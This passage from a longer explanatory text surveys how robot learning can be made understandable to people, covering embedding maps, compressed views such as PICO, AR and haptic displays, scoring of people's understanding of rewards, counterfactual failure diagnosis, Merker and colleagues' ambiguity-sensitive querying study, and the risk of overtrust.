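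Some robots, including some of the world-action models that Mai and colleagues compared, produce images of the future as part of their normal operation. A predicted frame could show the cup passing 5 centimetres from the laptop, giving the person a chance to stop the arm. A second later, they could compare the prediction with what happened. But the frame comes from a decoder too, so it can show a plausible laptop in the wrong place. The frame may also have little connection to the action the robot takes. In a model that predicts the future before choosing an action, an engineer can test this by editing the laptop out of the predicted frame and checking whether the detour disappears.

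### Maps of an embedding

Software can reduce the embedding of each scene in a robot's logs to two numbers and plot them as a dot on a flat map. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the flat projection that keeps the most variation. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed instead to keep each scene close to its nearest neighbours. People can then look for clusters and click on a dot to see its scene.

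Suppose an embedding has three entries that vary independently: the hand's position along the table, its height, and its distance from the laptop, all in centimetres. If the laptop distance varies least across the logs, PCA drops it from the map. Two scenes with embeddings (10, 20, 5) and (12, 20, 45) are then 2 centimetres apart on the map, although they are about 40 apart in the embedding. The cup is almost over the laptop in the first scene and well clear of it in the second, but a person looking at the map would think the robot barely distinguishes the two scenes.

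No method can always preserve the distances between scenes when it draws an embedding on a flat page. In an embedding with three entries, four scenes can all be equally different from one another, like the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges. Four dots on a flat page can't all be the same distance apart, so any map of these scenes shows some pairs as more alike than others. A wide gap on a PCA map does reflect a real distance in the embedding, because a projection can only bring dots closer together. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, the width of the gaps between clusters is not a reliable measure of how different the clusters are.

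Colouring each dot by the laptop distance measured in that scene can show whether the map's two coordinates preserve information about the distance. They do if the colour changes smoothly across the map. If the colours are mixed, the information may be missing from the embedding or only from the map. A probe fitted to the whole embedding is a better way to find out which.

A map can also contain the right information in a form that people can't read. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, generated clouds of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when viewed from the right angle. They started with a flat projection in which a machine could tell the shapes apart perfectly but people could not. They asked people to label the plots, trained a small network to imitate those labels, and rotated the projection until the network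 gave the correct labels more often. They repeated the process with the new projection.

Twelve computer science students labelled 15 plots in each of five rounds. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the last, and nine got every plot right by the end. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. It may have contributed, though, because the better projections always came later. An engineer could look for a readable map of a robot's embedding in the same way, but would need scenes with known laptop distances to decide which answers were correct.

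### Letting people work from the robot's view

The experiments with PICO and the scatterplots suggest that we can also find out what a picture contains by giving it to people in place of the original and seeing whether they can still do the task.

PICO's training relies on this idea. It randomly shows people either an original image or a compressed one and records what they do. A second network learns to judge from the original image and the person's action which of the two the person saw. PICO then learns to compress images so that the actions are indistinguishable from those of people who saw the originals. It doesn't need to know what the task is. Reddy and colleagues gave people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, several tasks, and PICO kept different details for each:

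| Task | What the images preserved | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Read a handwritten digit | The number | Handwriting style |
| Pick cars that look worth less than $20,000 | Overall shape and sportiness | Paint and background |
| Decide whether a car is dark or light | Colour | Pose and apparent price |
| Check whether a person's eyes are covered | Glasses | Hair colour and face |
| Check whether a person's head is covered | Hats | Eyes and other details |

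PICO could use fewer bits than a system that transmitted a random selection of features and still reach the same level of agreement with the actions people took on the originals.

In another study, 12 people played a car racing game and saw only compressed images, which used 85 bits per step instead of the 170 needed for all features. When the features were selected at random, the road could look straighter than it was, and players drove onto the grass. PICO's selection kept the nearby bends and discarded the road further ahead. All 12 players got much further with PICO than with random selection, and on average they did about as well as with uncompressed images. The researchers had trained PICO on a single pilot player, so the details that player needed were evidently useful to others too.

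Success in such a test shows only that the view preserves what the task requires. In a second study by Hilgard and colleagues, people used an artificial face whose expression depended on the application to decide whether to approve a loan. After six rounds of training, the faces raised accuracy from 57.5% to 69%, almost as much as showing people a computer's prediction. A linear map from the values that controlled the face could recover the interest rate, with an R² of 0.79, but nothing about the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The quality of people's decisions alone would not have revealed this omission.

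A display can also mislead people. In the first round of the loan study, when the facial expressions were still arbitrary, people decided less accurately with them than with no face at all. They used the faces even though they contained no useful advice.

For the coffee task, an engineer could ask someone to steer the arm from another room, using only images decoded from the robot's representation. The engineer would place the laptop at random on the left or right of the arm's path. Someone who couldn't tell where it was would have a 50% chance of choosing the safe side at each table, and only about a 2% chance of choosing it at 15 or more of 20 tables, so a score that high would be good evidence that the images show which side the laptop is on. To find out whether they also show how far away it is, the engineer would have to vary the distance and check whether people leave a suitable gap.

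Unlike Reddy and Hilgard, the engineer would have to keep the robot's representation fixed during the test, because training it to help the person would change what the engineer is trying to examine. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the decoder may have left out the laptop or drawn it in a way people couldn't read. A high score would show that the person can work out the distance, but the robot might still ignore it.

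### Drawing onto the table

A display can also show the robot's values where they apply. A projector can draw on the table, and an augmented-reality (AR) headset can add objects to the wearer's view of the table.

A display could show a translated distance of 20 centimetres as a circle of that radius around the hand. The software can draw the circle without knowing where the laptop is, and the person can see whether the laptop touches it. A line from the hand to the laptop would suggest that the robot has found the laptop, but f̂ outputs only a number, so the software would have to find the laptop itself to draw the line.

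If the robot has a separate function for the laptop feature, software can evaluate it at every point on the table and colour the result. With the feature from the coffee task, the colour would be strongest at the laptop and fade to nothing 30 centimetres away. When someone moves the laptop, the coloured area should move with it. If the colour stays along the table's edge, the person has found the problem without running a delivery. Making this picture is harder with a VLA, because the engineer would need a real or simulated image for every position of the hand.

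Most displays of robot learning show where the robot plans to go. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, tested two such displays with 12 people who taught a robot arm to put legs on a chair. The robot used several policies trained on the same corrections. It averaged their outputs to get its next waypoint, the position it would move to next, and counted as unsure if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Everyone taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order:

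- They watched the arm, with no display.
- A computer screen showed a simulated arm and a sphere at each waypoint, green if the robot was confident and red if it was unsure.
- An AR headset showed the waypoints in the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the robot approached a waypoint it was unsure about.

Without a display, people were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg the robot was working on, and corrected it for something it wasn't trying to do. This never happened with either display. The robot also learned to place its hand more accurately with either display than without one, and the headset and wristband led to significantly smaller errors than the screen. But participants gave the screen the highest preference ratings. Some found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, while others disliked having to look away from the robot to see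 the screen.

The study can't show whether the headset or the wristband reduced the errors, because nobody used one without the other. The participants were also young, averaging 25, and eight of the 12 had worked with a robot before. For the coffee task, the more important limit is that waypoints show a path but not the reason for it. The person could stop a bad path before the arm moved, but seeing a good path wouldn't help them much in predicting what the robot would do at the next table.

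The uncertainty signal has a similar weakness. If the laptop stood on the left in every demonstration, all the policies may have learned to keep right. Their outputs would then match even when the laptop was on the right, so the wristband would stay slack as the cup passed over the laptop.

### Screens, touch and sound

AR had a smaller advantage in other comparisons. Habibian and colleagues' review describes a study by Diehl and colleagues (2020) in which people judged whether simulated robot movements were correct. Participants made as many mistakes with AR as with a screen, although they found AR more natural. Distances are harder to judge on a screen because it shows the scene from one angle, so a cup that appears to be beside the laptop may be far behind it. This matters less if the person can rotate the view or if the display gives the distance as a number.

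Touch and sound suit simpler messages. The review suggests using pictures for information that changes continuously, such as a planned path, and a vibration or a beep for occasional alerts. In a study by Mullen and colleagues (2021), teams performed better with AR and a vibrating wristband together than with either alone. At the coffee table, a wristband could alert someone looking at their laptop that the robot is unsure what to do next, but they couldn't tell from the vibration whether the robot was unsure about the laptop or the cup.

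The location of the signal can provide some of that detail. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes inflatable pads around the robot's arm that people feel under their hands while guiding it. Habibian and colleagues describe a version in which the pads inflate at the joint the robot is unsure how to move. Losey's group found such pads better suited to teaching than devices people wear. The pads would not help someone who never touches the arm.

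Adding more signals doesn't always help. Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that extra channels can confuse people and reduce their trust, and that denser feedback can improve awareness of the situation but take more mental effort. Losey reports that, in his group's theoretical analysis, communication is not worthwhile if it could barely improve performance or if the person struggles to understand it. Someone who only wants to know whether their laptop is safe might struggle to understand a heat map of the whole camera image, while a coloured area on the table would answer their question at a glance.

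## Testing whether people understand the robot and can correct it

An explanation can be accurate without helping anyone. A person at the coffee table may agree that the labelled pictures make sense, then leave a laptop where the arm will carry the cup over it. Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what people think it has learned, and list measuring people's understanding as an open challenge. To measure it, researchers have to give people a task in which they use the explanation.

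### Four tests of understanding

In a prediction test, people say what the robot will do in a new scene, as when participants in Lee and colleagues' study drew the robot's route. Someone who lives with a robot needs to make similar predictions, but a correct prediction can come from a wrong belief. If the laptop is at the table's edge in every test scene, someone who thinks the robot avoids edges will predict the same detours as someone who knows it avoids laptops.

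Asking people which features the robot tracks, and how much each one matters to its decisions, would expose this mistake. However, Sanneman and Shah (2021) point out in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may know all the weights and still be unable to turn them into a plan.

In a detection test, people inspect a robot before it runs and say whether anything is wrong with it. The researchers plant faults in only some of the robots, because otherwise someone could get a perfect score by rejecting every robot.

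In a teaching test, people correct the robot and researchers measure how much its behaviour improves. This is the most practical of the tests, but the result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the person. The algorithm can make up for a person's poor understanding of the robot, or fail to learn from corrections based on a good one.

Some studies test understanding in more than one way. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people to predict the moves of a program playing a simple strategy game and to describe how it made decisions. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the program expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither.

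Many studies ask people for ratings instead. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot system that explained failures after they happened with one that predicted and explained problems in advance. People found the second system more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations easier to understand. These ratings matter because people may ignore explanations they dislike, but someone could rate a false explanation highly because it is clear. Ratings can also differ from performance. In the chair-assembly study, participants liked the computer screen best but taught the robot more accurately with the headset and wristband. Measures that involve no explanation, such as the similarity scores for CLEA's exemplars, are even weaker evidence of understanding.

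### Scoring what people know about a reward

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of how well people understand a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features. People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best trajectory themselves.

To score what people state, the researchers compare two sets of claims, such as "cup tilt matters more than height":

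score = (claims that both the person and the robot's reward support) / (claims that either supports)

Suppose the robot's reward gives most weight to cup tilt, then laptop distance, then height. This ranking implies three comparisons: tilt over laptop distance, tilt over height, and laptop distance over height. Someone who swaps the last two features gets two comparisons right and one wrong. The robot's set and the person's set share two comparisons and together contain four distinct ones, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

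Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, scored people's demonstrations with

BD = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

where R is the robot's reward for the best possible path, the person's path and the worst possible path. In the earlier example with the laptop, the robot could take 8 steps around it or 5 steps with 2 near it. If a step costs 1 and being near the laptop costs 2 more, the detour has a reward of −8 and the short path −9. Suppose the worst possible path has a reward of −20. A person who wrongly chooses the short path then scores 1 − 1/12, or 0.92. A high score can therefore hide a wrong belief when the wrong path is almost as good as the right one.

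The 2021 version of this formula divided by R_best alone, which fails when rewards are negative. The short path would score 1 − 1/(−8), or 1.125, more than the best path's score of 1. Researchers comparing scores between studies need to check which version each study used.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested scores of how well people understand a robot and found that they fell into two groups. One group measured how well a person's features and weights matched the robot's, and the other measured how well the resulting behaviour matched. A study that uses only one kind of score can therefore miss some of what people have or haven't understood.

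### How much to tell people

If a robot has a short list of named features, the obvious way to explain it is to show people the features and their weights. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah expected this to work best for simple robots. They expected demonstrations by the robot to work better as the reward, features and environment became more complex.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports their later experiments, which did not favour demonstrations in this way. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work, but direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity tested. The next best explanation was an abstraction, which combines several features into one broader concept. Full or nearly full information increased workload, but abstractions reduced it when the reward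 had many features.

An abstraction for the coffee task might combine the distances to the laptop and the phone into "distance to electronics". This is easier to remember, but it misleads people if the robot keeps well away from laptops but barely avoids phones. Sanneman and colleagues measured this trade-off using complexity, the number of bits of detail that the abstraction keeps, and distortion, the mean squared error of the rewards a person could predict from it.

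Suppose four positions of the arm have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Grouping the two good positions together and the two bad ones together gives average rewards of 0.9 and −0.9, with a distortion of 0.01. Grouping 1 with −0.8 and 0.8 with −1 gives averages of 0.1 and −0.1, with a distortion of 0.81. Both groupings split the positions into two equal halves, so both have a complexity of one bit, but only the first would be useful to a person.

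In the main experiment, 51 people saw heat maps that divided a grid of 25 cells into one to eight regions. They ranked features of the reward by importance and drew the best path across the grid. The researchers excluded six people, mainly for failing attention checks, and calculated correlations for two kinds of grid:

| Relationship | Reward falls smoothly with distance from one cell | Random rewards |
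|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

More distorted maps led to worse understanding, and more detailed maps led to more work, though not clearly in the smooth grid. The very strong correlations for feature ranking partly result from the study's design, because people never saw the true rewards and anyone who copied a distorted map perfectly would score poorly. The result shows that people could read the maps and believed them.

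Another 47 people worked with rewards that depended on colour. Distortion was again related to how well they ranked the features but not to how well they chose a path, a failure that a test of stated knowledge alone would have missed. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the heat maps were too complicated to use.

### Finding out why a robot failed

A policy that maps images directly to actions has no weights to show people, so when it fails, they have to guess which part of the scene was responsible. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes into the coffee table when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner might well blame the table rather than the unfamiliar mug.

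Their method shows the owner a counterfactual demonstration, a run by the same robot in a slightly different scene where it succeeds:

1. The owner watches the failure and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. Software edits the scene, for instance by turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and runs the robot's policy in each edited version.
3. It looks for the smallest edit after which the robot's actions match the owner's at every step, to within a set tolerance.
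4. The owner sees the failed and successful runs and says whether the edited concept should matter for the task.
5. If it shouldn't, the software makes copies of the owner's demonstration with other versions of that concept, such as mugs of every material, and fine-tunes the policy on them.

This explanation is arguably faithful, because the policy does behave differently after the edit. But several edits may fix the same failure, and the one the owner sees may not be the most useful. The method also needs a list of concepts to vary and software that can edit them realistically. Like a linear probe, it can therefore only find problems involving concepts that somebody thought to list.

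Peng and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people identify the concept that had changed. In a pilot study, none of five people identified it better than chance when shown only the failure. In the main study, 20 participants each completed 12 tasks in three simulated environments. An answer was correct only if it named both the object and the relevant property, such as its colour. People did significantly better with counterfactuals in all three environments, and the improvement was largest in a tabletop task with 29 shapes and 81 colours.

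The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The researchers call the study a comparison between groups, but they describe people answering first from the failure alone and then again after seeing the counterfactual. If everyone did both, a second look may have improved their answers even without the counterfactual. The task also came close to asking what differed between two scenes, so it is a good test of whether people can read the counterfactual, but not of whether they could predict the robot's next failure.

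People then had to decide whether the concept should matter. In some tasks it did, such as when the goal was the blue object and the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one. Participants correctly rejected the counterfactual in 79% of these cases. In the other 21%, their answer would have taught the robot to ignore something that mattered.

Better identification also led to more efficient fine-tuning. However, the researchers chose the right concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random one otherwise, rather than training a policy on each participant's own answers. They also generated the initial demonstrations by computer, so no participant went through the whole process of demonstrating, diagnosing and correcting.

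### A robot that asks about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues tested the full process, from explanation to correction, on a real robot arm. With their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the robot looks for features that a person may have neglected while demonstrating, names one, and asks for more demonstrations.

It starts from the observation that people handle a feature consistently when they pay attention to it. Suppose someone demonstrates the coffee task four times and passes the laptop at distances of 10, 20, 40 and 50 centimetres. The variance of those distances is about 333 square centimetres. If they had passed at 38, 40, 40 and 42 centimetres, it would have been less than 3.

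Whether 333 is high depends on how much the distance would vary anyway. The researchers simulate people who care about different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when the simulated person cares about it and when they don't. If a variance of 333 is nine times as likely from someone who neglects the laptop as from someone who cares about it, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected the laptop is 90%. ASQ makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and chooses the most probable set.

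Eight features already give 256 possible sets, and people are unlikely to want to answer questions about irrelevant objects, such as a fork. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore first removes features that a typical person would probably not consider necessary for the task.

A high variance can mean that the person neglected the laptop or that they don't care about it, so the robot fills in the template "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]" and asks the person to demonstrate the task again while focusing on that feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

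Because the detector looks for high variance, it would tend to miss poor coverage, which Merker and colleagues mention as one reason for ambiguous demonstrations. If the laptop always stood in a far corner during the demonstrations, for example, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and the robot could wrongly infer that the person was keeping it steady on purpose.

The robot learns from the old and new demonstrations together but assumes different values of β, the person's attention to each feature. For the original demonstrations, it sets β low for the laptop and high for the other features, and it reverses these settings for the new ones. If someone lets the cup tilt while concentrating on the laptop, the robot therefore doesn't learn that tilting is fine.

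In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, ASQ recovered the reward faster than asking about random features did. It came close to a version where the features the simulated person had neglected were specified in advance.

### What the sentence changed

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots then taught a Franka arm by guiding it across a table with a mug. Each person worked under three conditions, in varying order. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried out the movement it currently rated highest. In the explanation condition, it used the sentence from the template.

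Participants practised with cup angle as the neglected feature, then did one task where the neglected feature was distance to people and one where it was distance to the laptop. They gave three demonstrations per task, 216 in total. For each person, condition and task, the researchers added the demonstrations to a fixed initial set, trained a reward function on the combined set, and used the true reward to score the trajectories that the trained function rated highest.

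| Measure | Unguided | After a rollout | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | 0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The differences in reward between the explanation and each of the other conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. If the scale is the same as in the simulations, a difference of 0.021 is about 2% of the range of rewards among the test trajectories.

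The comparison combines the effects of the explanation and the special β values, because the researchers used those values only in the explanation condition. When they left the values out, the reward after the explanation changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

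Most of the benefit thus seems to have come from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations, but the sentence also contributed. Merker and colleagues argue that the robot can assume people focused on the laptop only if it has asked them to. Participants' reports support this, since with the explanation, nearly everyone said they had emphasised the feature it named. After watching a rollout, people often misidentified the feature the robot needed help with, which is more evidence that watching a robot doesn't reveal what it has misunderstood.

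The sentence also changed the demonstrations, though not always for the better, because participants controlled the other features less tightly. For example, when the robot asked about the distance to people, the distances participants kept from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. This looser control fits the β values the algorithm assumed.

But the feature the robot named also varied more between participants. In the laptop task, its standard deviation rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation, while the average hardly changed. Some people took "uncertain about the distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they otherwise would have. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Naming a feature is evidently not enough to tell people what the robot needs to learn about it.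 Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture, though a labelled example with the arm 30 centimetres from the laptop might be enough.

The study found no significant difference in workload, perhaps because people had to move the same arm along a similar path in every condition. Preferences were split. Those who liked the rollout said it gave them a concrete movement to repair, while those who liked the explanation said it showed them where to focus. One participant preferred no guidance because knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about the demonstration.

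### What the robot study leaves open

The explanation in the user study always named the right feature, so that the researchers could test whether it helps people teach, separately from how accurately the robot detects neglected features. They also told participants all four goals (keep the mug upright, low, and away from electronics and people) and repeated them before each condition. This gave everyone the same goals, so any difference would come from where the explanation directed their attention.

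These choices are sensible for studying attention, but they leave out much of what makes it hard to explain a robot to people at home. A household user has no list of goals to compare the robot with, and may not realise that the distance to a laptop is something a robot has to learn.

A wrong sentence could also do more harm than no sentence. Suppose someone neglected the laptop in the original demonstrations, but the robot asks about the cup. The algorithm then assumes that the person attended to the laptop, so it treats the erratic distances they kept from it as evidence that they don't care about it. In the new demonstrations, the algorithm largely disregards the laptop. The person could follow the request perfectly and end up with a robot that is less careful around laptops.

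The study's most important limit here is that the features already had names. Researchers had defined each feature by a formula, so the robot only had to insert a name such as "distance to the laptop" into its template. The study therefore tested the last step of the process that Bobu and colleagues proposed, in which a correct name leads to a better lesson. It did not test the translation function f̂, which would have to supply the name for a learned embedding.

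### When people believe a wrong explanation

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. An explanation can cause overtrust if people take a plausible account as proof that the robot works properly. The participants who copied distorted heat maps illustrate the risk, as do those who used the computer-generated faces in Hilgard and colleagues' loan study while the expressions were still meaningless. Both groups had little other information. At the coffee table, people can at least compare a label with the scene, but they can't see whether the robot acts on the label.

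People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Most of the 1,800 answers referred to mental capacities such as perceiving, wanting or thinking, even for the least human-looking robot. Someone who expects this might take "I am uncertain about the laptop" to mean that the robot knows coffee ruins electronics and will also protect a phone. The study suggests how an accurate explanation could mislead people, but it didn't measure whether they relied on robots too much.

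To measure overtrust, researchers need to include wrong explanations and report separately how people respond to them. Suppose a robot presents 50 labels, of which 40 are correct. One person accepts all 50. Another accepts 32 of the correct labels and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Both make 40 right decisions and score 80%, but the first person missed all 10 errors, while the second missed only two. Average trust ratings would not show this difference either.

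Showing how confident the robot is might reduce overtrust, but there is some reason to doubt that adding a percentage will help. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with computer agents, compared several kinds of explanation with no explanation. It reports benefits for counterfactuals and shortcomings for confidence scores. These results don't settle whether showing uncertainty can reduce overtrust in particular.

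Like a vibrating wristband, a figure such as "70% confident" doesn't show what the robot is unsure about. Merker and colleagues' sentence names the uncertain feature, which gives people something to act on. But the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong, as when several policies have all learned the same mistake. An engineer should therefore check that labels marked 90% certain are correct about nine times in ten, including in scenes unlike the training data.

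### Choosing the correction and checking it

The right correction for a mismatch depends on its cause. If the robot tracks the laptop but gives it too little weight, a few careful demonstrations may be enough. If it relies on something irrelevant, such as the material of the mug, examples in which only the material varies can teach it to ignore the material. If the laptop is missing from the representation, there is no weight to adjust, and someone has to add the feature first, for instance with feature traces. If only f̂ is wrong, the engineer needs to collect more labels rather than correct the robot.

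A person can also correct a reward by choosing between explanations. In an example from *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, the training data don't show whether a car should stop for dogs as well as pedestrians. The tester picks the explanation closest to the one their intended reward would produce, and this choice ranks one candidate reward above another without new driving data. People can therefore find and fix a mistake in a situation the robot has never encountered, as long as one of the candidate rewards is close to the one they want.

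The person then needs to know whether the correction worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this than to how robots learn from feedback. Corrections do not always help. In Merker and colleagues' study, additional demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average in both conditions without an explanation. A change that small would be hard to notice over a few deliveries. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct check, which measures how accurately a reward function reflects a person's preferences. For a robot without an explicit reward function, the engineer could show the person how it handles the same scenes before and after the correction. These should include scenes that the robot handled well before, since a correction about the laptop may have made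 it handle the cup less safely.
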